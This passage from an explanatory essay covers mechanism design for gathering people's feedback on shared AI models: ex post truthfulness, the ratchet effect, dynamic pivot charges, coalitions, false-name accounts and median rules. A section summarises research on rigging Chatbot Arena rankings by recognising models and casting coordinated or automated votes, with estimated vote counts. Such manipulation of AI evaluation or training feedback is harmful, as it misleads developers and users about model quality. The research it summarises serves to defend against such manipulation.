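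When values are interdependent, economists usually ask for ex post truthfulness, which means that honesty is best for each participant whatever information the others have, provided the others are honest too. *The limits of ex post implementation without transfers* (Feng, Niemeyer and Wu, 2023) uses a small example to show how hard this is to achieve without payments. Two people choose between a safe option, worth 0 to both, and a risky one. Each privately knows a number between -1 and 1, and values the risky option at their own number plus half of the other person's.

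Suppose the first person's number is -0.2. If the second person's is 0.8, both favour the risky option, which is worth 0.2 to the first and 0.7 to the second. If the second person's number is 0.2, the option is worth -0.1 to the first but still 0.1 to the second. If a rule chose the risky option in the first case and the safe one in the second, the second person would report 0.8 in both, so a truthful rule must choose the same option in both cases. Similar comparisons connect all the other cases, so the only ex post truthful rules ignore what both people report. Even dictatorship fails, because the dictator might choose differently after learning the other person's number.

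Payments solve the problem in this example. Whenever the risky option is chosen, the designer can pay each person half of the other's number, or charge them half its size if it is negative. The risky option is then worth the sum of the two numbers to each person, so they agree on when to choose it and neither has a reason to lie. If both numbers are positive, the organiser has to fund both payments.

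This solution relies on each person's information being a single number. A real pharmacist knows both their own stake in the change and what the tests found. Suppose a pharmacist's value for the change is the sum of the two. A pharmacist with a stake of +10 and evidence of -5 values the change at +5, and so does one with a stake of 0 and evidence of +5. Any set of charges gives these two the same incentives, although the citizen might want the change only in the second case. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) showed that when information has several dimensions, efficient mechanisms exist only in special cases, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

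In 2006 Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn, Moldovanu and Zame proved that the difficulty isn't limited to efficient mechanisms. Their theorem, which Feng and colleagues restate, applies under these conditions:

- Each participant's information is continuous and has more than one dimension.
- Values are interdependent and "generic", which excludes special cases that a tiny change in people's value functions would destroy.
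- Payments are allowed, and utility is quasilinear.
- The rule doesn't use lotteries.

Under these conditions, the only ex post truthful rules are those that make the same decision whatever anyone reports, except possibly at the edges of the type space.

At a point where new information would switch the decision, any participant who can cause the switch must be exactly indifferent between the options after the payments. Otherwise, they would gain by misreporting slightly to get the option they prefer. When information has several dimensions, the payments usually can't make all these participants indifferent at the same points.

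The exceptions to the theorem give a developer limited help. One is private values, and another is when other people's information simply adds to or subtracts from a person's value, because the designer can cancel that part with a payment. The second doesn't fit the citizen and the pharmacist, since evidence of errors matters more to a citizen who would lose 100 from a wrong dose than to one who would lose 30. Bikhchandani (2006) found an exception for private goods, where people care only about what they themselves receive, but a shared model isn't a private good because everyone receives the same one.

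Feng and colleagues show that without payments, the problem also arises when information has only one dimension, and that slight interdependence and slight disagreement between participants are enough to cause it. The result doesn't cover lotteries over three or more options, or cases where people have only coarse information, such as whether the evidence is good or bad.

A developer could avoid much of this by publishing the evidence before asking for reports, which would bring people's values closer to private values. That works if the developer already has the evidence or can trust whoever supplies it, but a pharmacist who stands to lose business may not be a trustworthy source.

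### Weaker assumptions about beliefs

Economists have responded to part of this problem by assuming less about what participants believe. In 1987 Robert Wilson criticised game theorists for treating too much as common knowledge, such as one person's estimate of another's preferences. He wrote that "only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality". Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, take this criticism as the starting point for their research.

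In the 1960s, John Harsanyi introduced the idea that a person's type can include beliefs about others, and beliefs about the others' beliefs, as well as preferences. Assuming less common knowledge then means allowing for more types. Some well-known results depend on leaving most of these types out. For example, Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that auctions designed to let the seller capture the bidders' entire gain fail unless each bidder's beliefs about the others reveal what that bidder would pay.

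Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, studied the requirement that honesty be a participant's best choice on average under every possible set of beliefs. This requirement is equivalent to ex post truthfulness for a rule that specifies one decision for each combination of preferences. The two are also equivalent when utility is quasilinear and payments are unrestricted, but the equivalence can fail when the budget has to balance. If values are private, ex post truthfulness is the same as truthfulness in the strict sense. A developer who knows nothing about participants' beliefs therefore has a good reason to use VCG, which would remove A's incentive to exaggerate in the example with B's uncertain loss.

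This approach drops the assumption of shared beliefs but still assigns every type a definite preference. A larger type space can include someone who is unsure what others want, but not someone who has no view or whose view depends on how the question is worded. The designer still has to list the possible decisions and know how each person's value depends on everyone's information.

When values are interdependent, the approach leads to the standard that the 2006 theorem shows to be almost unattainable. A developer can relax that standard by again assuming that participants share beliefs, but citizens who have never met have little basis for agreeing on how likely a pharmacist is to have found a fault. Departments that buy a model for work they know well are closer to having private values and settled preferences.

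## What changes when people report repeatedly?

Developers keep retraining their models, so even departments that know what they want have to report more than once. The VCG proof covers one decision and one payment. If a developer runs the mechanism every month, participants also have to consider how today's report will affect later models, what the developer will learn from it and how other people will respond.

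Suppose A, B and C face a decision with the original stakes every month, and the developer publishes their reports. In the first month, A reports +30, gets the change and pays 25. B now knows that A would pay up to 30. In the second month, B, annoyed at losing, reports -24 instead of -20, which raises A's charge to 29 without changing the decision. B neither gains nor loses by this, so the one-round guarantee doesn't prevent it.

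A could have reported +26 in the first month and got the same decision for the same charge. B would then have hesitated to claim a loss of 21 or more, for fear of blocking the change and being charged for blocking it, so A's second charge would have stayed below 26. If A can predict the others' reports, the lie costs nothing in the first month and saves at least 3 in the second.

### The ratchet effect

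The developer can also use what it learns from earlier reports. Suppose a provider charges clinics a yearly fee for a say in a shared medical model. Taking part is worth 20 a year to some clinics and 10 to the rest, and the provider thinks 60 percent are in the lower group. If it can set only one fee, it earns the most by charging 10. A fee of 20 would average only 8 per clinic, because most clinics would refuse.

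In the first year, the provider charges every clinic 10 and asks each one how much taking part is worth to it. In the second year, it charges each clinic the amount that clinic reported. The table shows the choice for a clinic whose true value is 20.

| Report in year one | Gain in year one | Fee in year two | Gain in year two | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (honest) | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
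| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Every clinic reports 10, so the provider learns nothing. It could try to encourage honest reports by taking 12 off the first year's fee for any clinic that reports 20. An honest high-value clinic would then gain 22 in total, more than the 20 it would gain by reporting 10. But a clinic in the lower group could also report 20, collect the discount and leave when the fee went up.

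Economists call this the ratchet effect and first noticed it in centrally planned economies, where factories held down their output so the planner wouldn't demand more the next year. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who doesn't know whether a factory is efficient and can revise its terms after one year.

In a simple case of the model, the planner pays a bonus of 1 per unit. Producing y units costs an inefficient factory y²/2 and an efficient one y²/4, so the inefficient factory earns the most by producing 1 unit and the efficient one by producing 2. An efficient factory that produces only 1 unit in the first year earns 0.75 instead of 1. In the second year, the planner deducts a lump sum equal to the profit it expects the factory to make, which is 1 if it believes the factory is efficient and 0.5 if it believes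 the factory is inefficient. An efficient factory that fooled the planner by producing 1 unit therefore keeps 0.5 in the second year instead of nothing. This is more than the 0.25 it gave up in the first year, so it gains by hiding its efficiency.

Freixas and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how the first-year cost of hiding compares with the later gain. The gain is largest when the planner is sure that low output means an inefficient factory, and it shrinks if the planner suspects that some efficient factories are hiding. If hiding costs more than the largest possible gain, no factory hides. If it costs less than the gain from leaving the planner's initial beliefs unchanged, every efficient factory hides. Between these limits, an efficient factory hides with some probability. In the example, the planner would have to raise the first-year bonus to about 1.41 to stop all hiding.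 In some cases the planner does best to set first-year terms that an inefficient factory can't accept, even though the planner would want both kinds to operate if there were only one year.

Complete honesty is even harder to obtain with more than two types. Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, studied a similar relationship with a continuous range of abilities and proved that no first-period scheme leads every type to reveal its ability.

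These results are theorems, but researchers have also observed this behavior in workplaces. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites studies from 1931, 1952 and 1979 that documented workers restricting their output. It also gives the example of sales staff, whose quotas employers often adjust based on past sales.

VCG avoids the ratchet effect as long as the developer never uses a participant's old reports to set that participant's new terms. The effect would return if the developer used A's first report to set a minimum charge for A, or to estimate how much A's money should count. Terms can also get worse without a charge for influence. For example, a free user who gives high ratings to detailed medical answers may be showing the provider which feature to move to a paid plan.

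### Charging for effects on the future

A developer that never exploits old reports can still make bad decisions by running ordinary VCG every month. Suppose that making the original change now would rule out an update next month that would be worth 18 to B and cost C 10. The update would bring the group a net gain of 8, and the change would bring only 5, so the group should wait for the update. (The example ignores any preference for having things sooner.)

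B expects to gain 18 from the update but to pay 10 for overriding C, so B values the update at 8 and reports -28 for the change. C expects to lose 10 from the update and reports +5. With A's +30, the total is +7, so the change goes ahead. The mechanism treats B's expected payment as a loss to the group, although the money would only go to the developer.

If everyone already knew what they would want next month, the developer could avoid this by asking once about both months together. That stops working when people learn more as time passes. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, designed a charge for this situation. In each period, participants report what they want now and what they expect to want later. The mechanism chooses the plan with the highest expected total value and charges participant i

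```
p_i = [ O_i(d_i) − O_i(d*) ] + δ · [ F_i(d_i) − F_i(d*) ]
```

Here d* is today's decision and d_i is the decision that would have been best for the others without i. O_i is the others' total value today. F_i is the most the others could expect to get without i from the next period onwards, after a given decision today. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, makes later value count for less.

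In the example, the mechanism leaves the model unchanged this month. B pays 25 for overriding A and C, and another 10 next month when the update goes ahead. B gains 18 from the update and ends at -17, compared with -20 if this month's change had gone ahead. A and C pay nothing.

The future term can also lower a charge. In a simpler example from the same paper, people queue to use a facility that completes one task per period. Suppose three tasks are worth 10, 8 and 5, and each period's delay reduces a task's value by a tenth. The person with the most valuable task goes first and pays 1.25, the value the other two lose by waiting one more period. If the facility could complete only one task ever, the charge would be 8.

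The proof resembles the one for ordinary VCG. From any point onwards, each participant's expected gain equals what their presence adds to the total value, so each participant wants the plan with the highest total. However, the guarantee is weaker than strict truthfulness because it holds only if the others are honest too. If they are, honesty is best whatever they currently want and whatever has happened so far. The guarantee therefore doesn't rule out spiteful reports like B's in the second month.

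### What happens to the money

The charges are never negative, so the organiser may be left with money in every period. Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, showed how to balance the budget instead. Bergemann and Välimäki describe an earlier version of that work as extending the idea behind d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's mechanism to many periods. Athey and Segal's mechanism has similar drawbacks, as the table shows.

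| | Bergemann and Välimäki | Athey and Segal |
|---|---|---|
| Money left over | Possible in every period | None |
| When honesty is best | Whatever the others currently want, if they are honest | On average, given beliefs about the others |
| Willingness to take part | Guaranteed in every period | Needs further conditions, such as patient participants |

The guarantee about taking part compares participants' results with what they would get if they left and the others carried on deciding without them.

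### A provider that retrains at will

Both designs assume quasilinear utility, an assumption that fits less well when charges add up over time. If a hospital has a fixed annual budget, its payments earlier in the year may affect what it can report in December.

The designer must also know how people's preferences are likely to change. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that everyone knows the probability of each change in a participant's type, given today's decision, and that these changes are independent across participants. A news story about a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose would violate independence by changing many people's preferences at once. The probabilities would be hard to estimate if preferences about AI change as irregularly as the moral judgments that Keswani and colleagues studied. Bergemann and Välimäki also fix the set of possible decisions from the start, but a developer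 rarely knows what next year's model will be able to do.

A designer that wants the highest total value must honour the charges it has announced for the current period, but it doesn't need to commit to a long-term plan. The plan that looks best today will still look best tomorrow unless new information changes it, and the mechanism allows for new information. A designer that wants revenue has a reason to exploit what it has learned, as the clinics' provider did, so it must commit in advance if it wants honest reports.

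AI companies need revenue, so participants have grounds to doubt that a provider will keep putting total value first. A provider can also change what a rating counts for, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it added a training signal based on users' clicks. The planner in the model by Freixas and colleagues would never lose by committing, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. They suggest several reasons why real planners still don't:

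- Nobody may believe the promise.
- A new planner may not feel bound by a predecessor's plan.
- Writing a plan for every case is expensive, especially when the planner expects to receive new information.

All of these could apply to a company that changes its managers, products and training methods every few months.

The dynamic pivot mechanism can handle users who come and go by treating people who haven't arrived yet, or have left, as temporarily indifferent to every decision. It bases charges on current reports, so it doesn't require a record of a returning user's earlier reports. But it requires estimates of how likely people are to arrive and what they will probably want, because today's charges include the expected effects on those future users.

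The developer also has to collect each charge immediately. If people could pay later, someone could get the model they wanted and close their account before the bill came. Bergemann and Välimäki prove that, when the range of possible preferences is wide enough, only their payment schedule keeps people honest and willing to take part in an efficient plan without charging or paying those who no longer affect any decision. That range must include the preferences of someone who cares about a single decision today and nothing afterwards. Their result rules out deferred bills and deposits, so the developer has no way to charge unpaid users, who have no payment method on file.

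### Steering an algorithm by holding back

People who pay nothing can still try to influence what a system does next. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses users who deliberately ignore content they would enjoy so that an algorithm will offer them something better. In this model, users make a considered decision about whether to engage, but impulse determines how long they stay engaged. The algorithm's objective is long engagement, and it infers each user's type and adapts its suggestions to that type.

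One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that keeps people talking but delays their progress. Suppose a conversation in this mode is worth 8 to a user and one in a more challenging mode is worth 10, but affirming conversations last twice as long. If the user always engages, the chatbot has no reason to leave the affirming mode. If the user refuses one affirming conversation, they lose 8 now and gain an extra 2 in each later conversation. Let r_a be the value of the tempting option and r_b the value of the better one. Shirali proves that refusing is worthwhile only if

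```
number of interactions the user plans over > r_b / (r_b − r_a)
```

which is 5 here. This threshold applies when other users like the tempting option enough for the algorithm to offer it by default. Users who look less far ahead always engage, and the algorithm keeps giving them the option it prefers.

A slightly annoying way to signal dislike can help. Suppose the user can click a button to do this, and the nuisance of clicking is equivalent to a loss of 1. The user can then accept about half of the affirming conversations and still reveal what they want. The immediate loss falls from 8 to about 5, and the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The nuisance makes the signal informative, much as a charge would, but nobody receives any money.

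The paper contains only theorems, which assume that users know what each option is worth to them, that users' interests stay fixed during a session, and that the algorithm is given a description of how each type of user behaves. The theorems also concern a system that adapts to each user separately. With a shared model, a lone user who refused to engage would bear the whole loss and have almost no effect on what the developer did next.

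Shirali cites evidence from research on recommender systems, which choose the songs or videos a platform suggests. Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) showed that users who think ahead, especially those in a minority, tend to emphasize how their tastes differ from other people's. A jazz fan might skip a pop song they like to avoid being offered more pop. According to Shirali, laboratory and online experiments by Haupt and colleagues, and by Cen and colleagues (2024), support the prediction that users behave strategically in this way. A developer that treats every click as a plain preference may therefore misread users who think ahead.

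### Paying for repeated comparisons

Landolt and colleagues' scheme for scheduling household electricity shows what a developer could do if it could pay people over many rounds. In its repeated form, the scheme alternates between asking households comparison questions and using their answers. While answering, each household receives a fixed payment per comparison, equal to twice the highest cost the model allows. Its answers affect neither that payment nor its schedule in those rounds. The operator then estimates every household's costs and sets schedules and VCG payments for a number of rounds before asking again. These intervals grow as the estimates improve. With 60 questions per stage, the first interval lasts 50 rounds, the fourth 100 and the ninth 150.

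Landolt and colleagues' electricity scheme builds on work by Kandasamy and colleagues (2023), in which participants instead report a number for the value they got from each outcome, and the designer chooses from a finite list of options. Both schemes make honesty optimal only in the long run. Landolt and colleagues prove that a household's total gain from lying over T rounds of their scheme grows no faster than about T^(2/3). The bound on the average gain per round therefore shrinks, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

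The researchers also simulated consumers who overstated or understated their costs in the one-off version of the scheme. After 1,000 questions, the most a consumer gained by lying was 0.03, compared with 0.22 under a rule that paid consumers their estimated costs. The researchers programmed the lies, so the simulation tests the payment rule and doesn't show how real households would behave.

The scheme avoids the ratchet effect because a household's answers can change its VCG payment only by changing the schedule. If an operator later used the answers to find out which households would accept less money, households would have a reason to exaggerate their costs. The guarantee also assumes that each household's costs stay the same, but people's preferences about a chatbot may change.

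## What happens when participants coordinate or open several accounts?

Every guarantee so far, for one round or many, applies when one person lies and everyone else's reports stay the same. Two people who lie together can avoid the charge altogether.

In the original example, the change was worth +30 to A, -20 to B and -5 to C, and B would have had to pay 25 to block it alone. Suppose B and C each report -100. The total is -170, so the developer leaves the model unchanged. If either of them had stayed out, the total would have been -70 and the decision would have been the same. Since neither report changes the decision on its own, neither B nor C pays anything.

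| Reports | Total | Charges | B's result | C's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | +5 | A pays 25 | -20 | -5 |
| Only B says -100 | -75 | B pays 25 | -25 | 0 |
| Only C says -100 | -90 | C pays 10 | 0 | -10 |
| B and C both say -100 | -170 | None | 0 | 0 |
| B says -100 from each of two accounts | -175 | None | 0 | 0 |

This is consistent with the proof that VCG is truthful. Whatever C reports, B does at least as well by truthfully reporting -20 as by reporting -100. B's lie helps only C, by removing C's charge, and C's lie helps B in the same way. The proof doesn't rule out participants lying to help each other.

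B and C don't need a binding contract either. Once C reports -100, B gains nothing by going back to -20, and the same is true of C. The risk is that one of them never meant to take part. If C reports honestly, B pays 25. People who want the same outcome may not have to talk to each other. A widely read post that tells opponents of a change to enter the lowest number on the form could be enough.

With a second account, B can block the change without having to trust anybody. The last row of the table shows B doing this at no cost while C reports honestly. Similarly, A can report +30 from each of two accounts and get the change for free instead of paying 25.

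If both A and B exaggerate from several accounts, they can again face charges. Suppose A reports +100 from each of two accounts and B reports -100 from each of two. With C's -5, the total is -5 and the change fails. Removing either one of B's accounts would raise the total to +95 and the change would go ahead, so B owes 95 on each account and pays 190 to avoid a loss of 20. Exaggerating from several accounts is safe only for someone who can guess roughly what everyone else will report.

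### How big a group has to be

Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no mechanism can always pick the decision with the highest total value, give each individual an incentive to report honestly, and also resist coalitions. This is true even if the mechanism only has to resist coalitions of one particular size, such as pairs. A designer who knows in advance who is working with whom can avoid the problem by treating each coalition as a single participant.

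They also studied how much a coalition can gain when its members are unsure what others will report. In a large population, each member's best lie is to report roughly what the decision is worth to the whole coalition. Ten people with a $1 stake each would all report $10. Members therefore need to know how many others are in the coalition, which makes it harder to coordinate without communicating.

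Green and Laffont proved that as the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any small coalition can give each of its members more than a fixed gain. The result covers only coalitions smaller than about the sixth root of the population, which is ten people in a population of one million.

The earlier example shows why the limit matters. With a million participants whose stakes are about $1, the reports usually add up to within about $1,000 of zero. Ten supporters who each report $10 gain about 1.6 cents apiece, after allowing for the charges they might face. A hundred supporters who each report $100 raise the chance of getting the change from 54 percent to near certainty and can expect to pay almost nothing.

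Green and Laffont gave other reasons not to worry about larger coalitions: members may not do their part, enforcing the agreement is expensive, exaggerated numbers are easy to spot, and the authorities can infiltrate the group. Some of these reasons have weakened since 1979. Messaging a hundred people now costs nothing, and a person with a hundred accounts has no other members to persuade and none who might break the agreement or inform on the group. Exaggerated numbers are still easy to spot, but a developer that discards them has to decide which large numbers reflect genuine stakes.

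### Giving up strength of feeling

Political parties and interest groups coordinate people who want the same thing. For this reason, Bierbrauer (2009), in *Optimal Income Taxation and Public Goods Provision in a Large Economy*, considers it too optimistic to treat honesty as a trivial problem in a large population just because a single report hardly ever changes anything. The paper adds the requirement that no like-minded group can gain by lying together about a public good. Under this requirement, the group's incentives replace the individual's for reports about the public good.

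*Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) shows how requiring a mechanism to withstand coalitions restricts the choice of mechanism. In its example, ten people decide whether to build something that costs 4 per person. It is worth 3 to seven of them and 10 to the other three. The total value of 51 exceeds the total cost of 40, so a VCG mechanism builds it and charges everyone 4, and each of the seven loses 1. If one of them reports 0 instead of 3, the total falls only to 48 and the outcome doesn't change. If all seven report 0, the total falls to 30, the project is rejected and nobody pays. The seven don't need to bribe one another, since they all prefer this result.

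They prove that if a mechanism treats participants alike and has to resist individual lies and coalitions, whatever people believe about each other, it can only count how many people favour each option, and payments can depend only on which option wins. This holds even if the mechanism only has to resist coalitions that make no side payments and that no smaller group of members would want to betray.

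A designer who worries about coalitions therefore has to give up measuring how strongly people feel, which was the main reason to use VCG instead of a vote. In the original example, a majority vote defeats the change by two to one. B and C get the same result by colluding and misreporting their values under VCG, and A loses 30 either way.

### False names and invented rivals

Internet auctions raised the question of multiple accounts well before AI feedback did. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) describes a bidder who values each of two goods at 7 and both together at 14. A rival wants only the pair and bids 12. Under one name, the bidder wins both goods and pays 12. Under two names, each bidding 7 for one of the goods, the bidder still wins both, but each name pays only 5, the difference between the rival's 12 and the other name's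 7, for a total of 10.

They prove that when bidders can bid on combinations of goods, no auction can always allocate the goods efficiently and also prevent bidders from ever gaining by using false names. But bidders can't gain from false names under VCG if an extra bidder adds less to the total value when there are already more bidders. This holds when the goods are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the last.

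Decisions about a shared model fail this condition, because accounts that want the same thing reinforce each other. In the original example, the best total for B and C without A is 0, from making no change. One account reporting +30 raises the best total to 5, and a second identical account raises it by another 30.

Rothkopf (2007) explains in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* that the pricing rule also makes collusion stable. Suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and 90, and the first bribes the second not to compete. Under VCG, where the winner of a single item pays the second-highest bid, the first can still bid 100. The second then can't profit by breaking the deal, because a bid of 90 would lose. In a sealed auction where the winner pays their own bid, the first has to bid low, say 10, to benefit from the deal, so the second can break it and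 win the item with a bid of 11.

The organiser can cheat too. If the top bids are 15 and 10, an organiser who adds a false bid of 14 collects an extra 4 from the winner. A developer running the original example could invent a participant who reports -4. The change would still go ahead, but A's charge would rise from 25 to 29. Rothkopf notes that giving the bids to a trusted third party only partly solves this, because an organiser who can guess the bids can ask an ally to submit the false one. Participants could check the charge if the developer published every report with the name behind it, but many people wouldn't want their views on medical or political questions made public.

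### Rigging the ranking of AI models

Most of the evidence on how easily people could manipulate AI feedback comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a public ranking, which companies use to promote their models. Nobody pays to vote, and the comparisons are similar in form to those used in RLHF, although the ranking doesn't train any model.

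The site hides the models' names until after the vote so that people can't favour a particular company. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a voter could still recognise a chosen model's responses more than 95 percent of the time. In its simulation of dishonest voting on a copy of the site's data, moving the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took about 3,100. Since the site picks the models at random, a dishonest voter would have to go through roughly 45,000 comparisons to cast the votes in the first case and 206,000 in the second.

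Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated a more efficient strategy, which raised a model's rank by adding only hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million real ones. They tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. An earlier paper, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), found that rankings shift substantially if a tenth of the votes are dishonest. It also showed, through tests on the live site, that automated votes could get past the bot detection used at the time.

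None of this evidence comes from a real campaign. Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it didn't know of any attempt to manipulate its ranking, but a successful attempt might well go unnoticed. People have a motive to try, because a high rank brings publicity and people bet on the results. Struct's *Will Meituan have the best AI model* shows a betting contract that is settled by the ranking, and lists $1.97 million in trades on a similar question about Anthropic.

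A company can also gain by submitting several entries. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, critics accused Arena in 2025 of letting large providers test many versions of a model privately and list only the best performer. Arena disputed how much this helps, estimating the advantage at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and saying that it disappears as new votes come in. Voters can't settle such a dispute themselves because they depend on the operator for the data.

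Close rankings can change without any dishonesty. The Decoder reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top-ranked model by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. In both, the leading model had lost to a much weaker one. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert raters, was much more robust. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 ratings to change the leader.

These figures probably overstate the danger for training. First place on a public ranking is valuable even when the top two models are almost equally good, whereas a developer that picks the worse of two nearly equal behaviours does little harm. People who rig a ranking can also see it change, while those who send a developer dishonest ratings may wait months for the next model and still not know whether they had any effect. But a group that cares about a single topic needs less influence than one trying to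 change an overall score. On the rarely rated questions mentioned earlier, a few hundred coordinated ratings could make up most of the data.

### Rules without payments

The Arena results show that the problem can arise without payments, since the site neither charges voters nor pays them. Any rule that gives more weight to more accounts gives a person with several accounts more influence than a person with one. Ordinary RLHF does this because developers pool the comparisons.

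VCG makes each false account far more powerful than a majority vote does, because reports can be as large as the form allows. Suppose a million people have stakes of $1 and 51 percent of them support a change, so honest reports add up to +20,000. An opponent with two accounts can report -100,000 from each, block the change and pay nothing. If the developer caps reports at 100, the opponent needs about 200 accounts. In a majority vote, which amounts to a cap of 1, the opponent needs about 20,000.

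Coalitions matter less in a vote between two options. B and C can't do better than to vote against the change, and they would do so without any agreement. With more options, or with an average as in the earlier bluntness example, groups can again gain by coordinating. The median, the middle answer when answers are put in order, resists such coalitions under some conditions, but extra accounts still shift it. Participants with a fixed stock of points may trade or pool them.

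Resisting coalitions and resisting false accounts are separate properties. Yokoo and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery for a single item, open to everyone willing to pay a fixed price. No group can gain by lying about its values, but anyone can improve their chances by entering twice. Random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and does what that person wants, has the same flaw. If B opens a second account in the three-person example, B's chance of deciding rises from a third to a half.

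If a rule lets anyone veto a change, opening extra accounts gives no advantage, because a second veto has no further effect. But with a million participants, someone would veto almost every change.

### Identity checks and random selection

The simplest countermeasures make extra votes harder to cast. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes several that Chatbot Arena already had or was adding: logins, limits on voting speed, tests that screen out bots, and software that looks for malicious users. The researchers estimate that together these substantially raise the cost of rigging the ranking. They are cheap and require little effort from honest users, but none of them verifies that two accounts belong to different people.

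A site can also look for suspicious voting patterns afterwards and discard those votes, but dishonest ratings may resemble those of people with unusual tastes. The two votes that decided the top place in the MIT and IBM analysis were atypical, but a voter may have sincerely preferred the weaker model's answer. Filtering the harm ratings discussed earlier for consistency left a panel with stricter views, so a filter meant to remove fraud could also change whose preferences the model reflects. Coordinated votes from real people are even harder to classify. A patients' association that urges its members to rate medical answers is organising a coalition, but it is also doing its normal work of representing patients.

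Checking identity documents would go further, because B can't block the change alone if each person can have only one account. B could still block it with C, since both are real people. Rothkopf writes that an organiser is exposed to false names unless it has "complete control of the identities and contractual arrangements between all of the bidders". A developer might be able to control identities through a national identity scheme, but to control the arrangements it would have to know about every understanding between its users.

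Identity checks also reduce privacy. A user who rates an answer about depression or an abortion may only be willing to do so anonymously, and a developer that stores names alongside ratings creates a record that others could steal or demand. People without the right documents can't take part, and many others won't bother to verify their identity just to give a thumbs-down. The feedback would then come from people who trust the company with their identity. An outside body could confirm that each account belongs to a different person without telling the developer who they are, but participants would have to trust that body as well.

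A VCG mechanism needs some of this information anyway, because the developer has to bill participants. Requiring a separate payment card for each account would deter casual cheating but exclude people without cards. Departments and hospitals have contracts that make false accounts difficult, but they can coordinate easily because there are few of them, they know each other's needs, and they may deal with each other for years.

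Random selection works against coalitions even when the organiser can't identify them. Green and Laffont proposed running the mechanism on a sample of the population for this reason. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million form a coalition, and the developer draws 100 people at random to decide. The chance that at least two members are drawn is only about 0.5 percent, and a member drawn alone still faces the ordinary charge. Members don't know in advance which of them to coordinate with, and most of their organising effort is wasted.

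The organiser has to draw from people rather than accounts, because someone who adds 10,000 false accounts to a pool of a million has about a 26 percent chance of holding at least two of the 100 places. Citizens' panels often avoid this by drawing names or addresses from an existing list, but a global chatbot has no list of everyone it affects. The organiser also has to keep outsiders from approaching the panel's members once they are chosen, because a vote in a group of 100 is worth more to an outsider than a vote among a million.

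Sampling also makes the process less open. A pharmacist who has noticed a dangerous pattern in a model's answers can't volunteer for a panel chosen by lot, and the panel may include no speakers of a rare language. The developer can let everyone submit evidence while only the panel votes. This keeps organised groups from outvoting others, but they can still influence what the panel reads.

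## Which rules are truthful with no payments at all?

A vote between two options is truthful without payments, and even a coalition can't gain by voting dishonestly. Decisions about a shared model usually involve more than two options. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that dictatorship is then the only truthful rule, unless the designer rules out some preferences or uses lotteries.

### The median of five numbers

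Suppose five participants choose how blunt a shared model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Their favourite levels are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 10, and each likes a level less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the developer adopts the median favourite, the bluntness level is 4. The mean would be 4.6.

| Misreport | Median | Mean |
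|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4.6 |
| The participant who wants 5 reports 7 | 4 | 5 |
| The participant who wants 3 reports 0 | 4 | 4 |
| The participant who wants 5 reports 2 | 3 | 4 |

Under the mean, the participant who wants 5 can get it by reporting 7. Under the median, reporting 7, or even 10, doesn't change the result, because 5 is already above the median. This participant can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which moves it further from 5. The same argument applies to those who want less than 4, and the participant who wants 4 already has it.

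The median stays truthful even if participants dislike excessive bluntness more than excessive gentleness, or the reverse, but it requires that nobody likes both extremes better than the middle. The earlier example had three levels of caution about medicine doses: the dose alone (0), the dose with a warning (1) and a referral to a pharmacist (2). Suppose one participant wants level 1 and another wants level 2. A third likes level 0 best but finds warnings confusing, and so prefers level 2 to level 1. If this participant honestly reports 0, the median is 1, their worst outcome. If they falsely report 2, the median is 2, which they prefer.

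*Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability* explains the general principle that excluding some preferences can make honesty the best choice for everyone who remains. But the developer can't enforce the exclusion, and people with other preferences may gain by lying if they take part anyway.

The developer can adjust the median by adding fixed ballots. Two fixed ballots at 0 lower the result in the example from 4 to 3, and four lower it to 1, the lowest level that any participant wants. A developer could use fixed ballots to make a gentle model harder to overturn. Honesty remains the best choice for participants, because a fixed ballot acts like another participant whose report never changes. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) considered rules that ask single-peaked participants only for their favourite level. He proved that every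 such rule that is truthful, efficient and treats participants alike is a median with fewer fixed ballots than participants.

If every participant loses the same amount for each step away from their favourite, the plain median also gives the lowest total loss. But suppose the participant who wants 10 loses five units per step and the others lose one. The total loss is then 35 at level 4 and 27 at level 10. The median stays at 4 because the participant cannot report how much each step matters.

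### What lotteries allow

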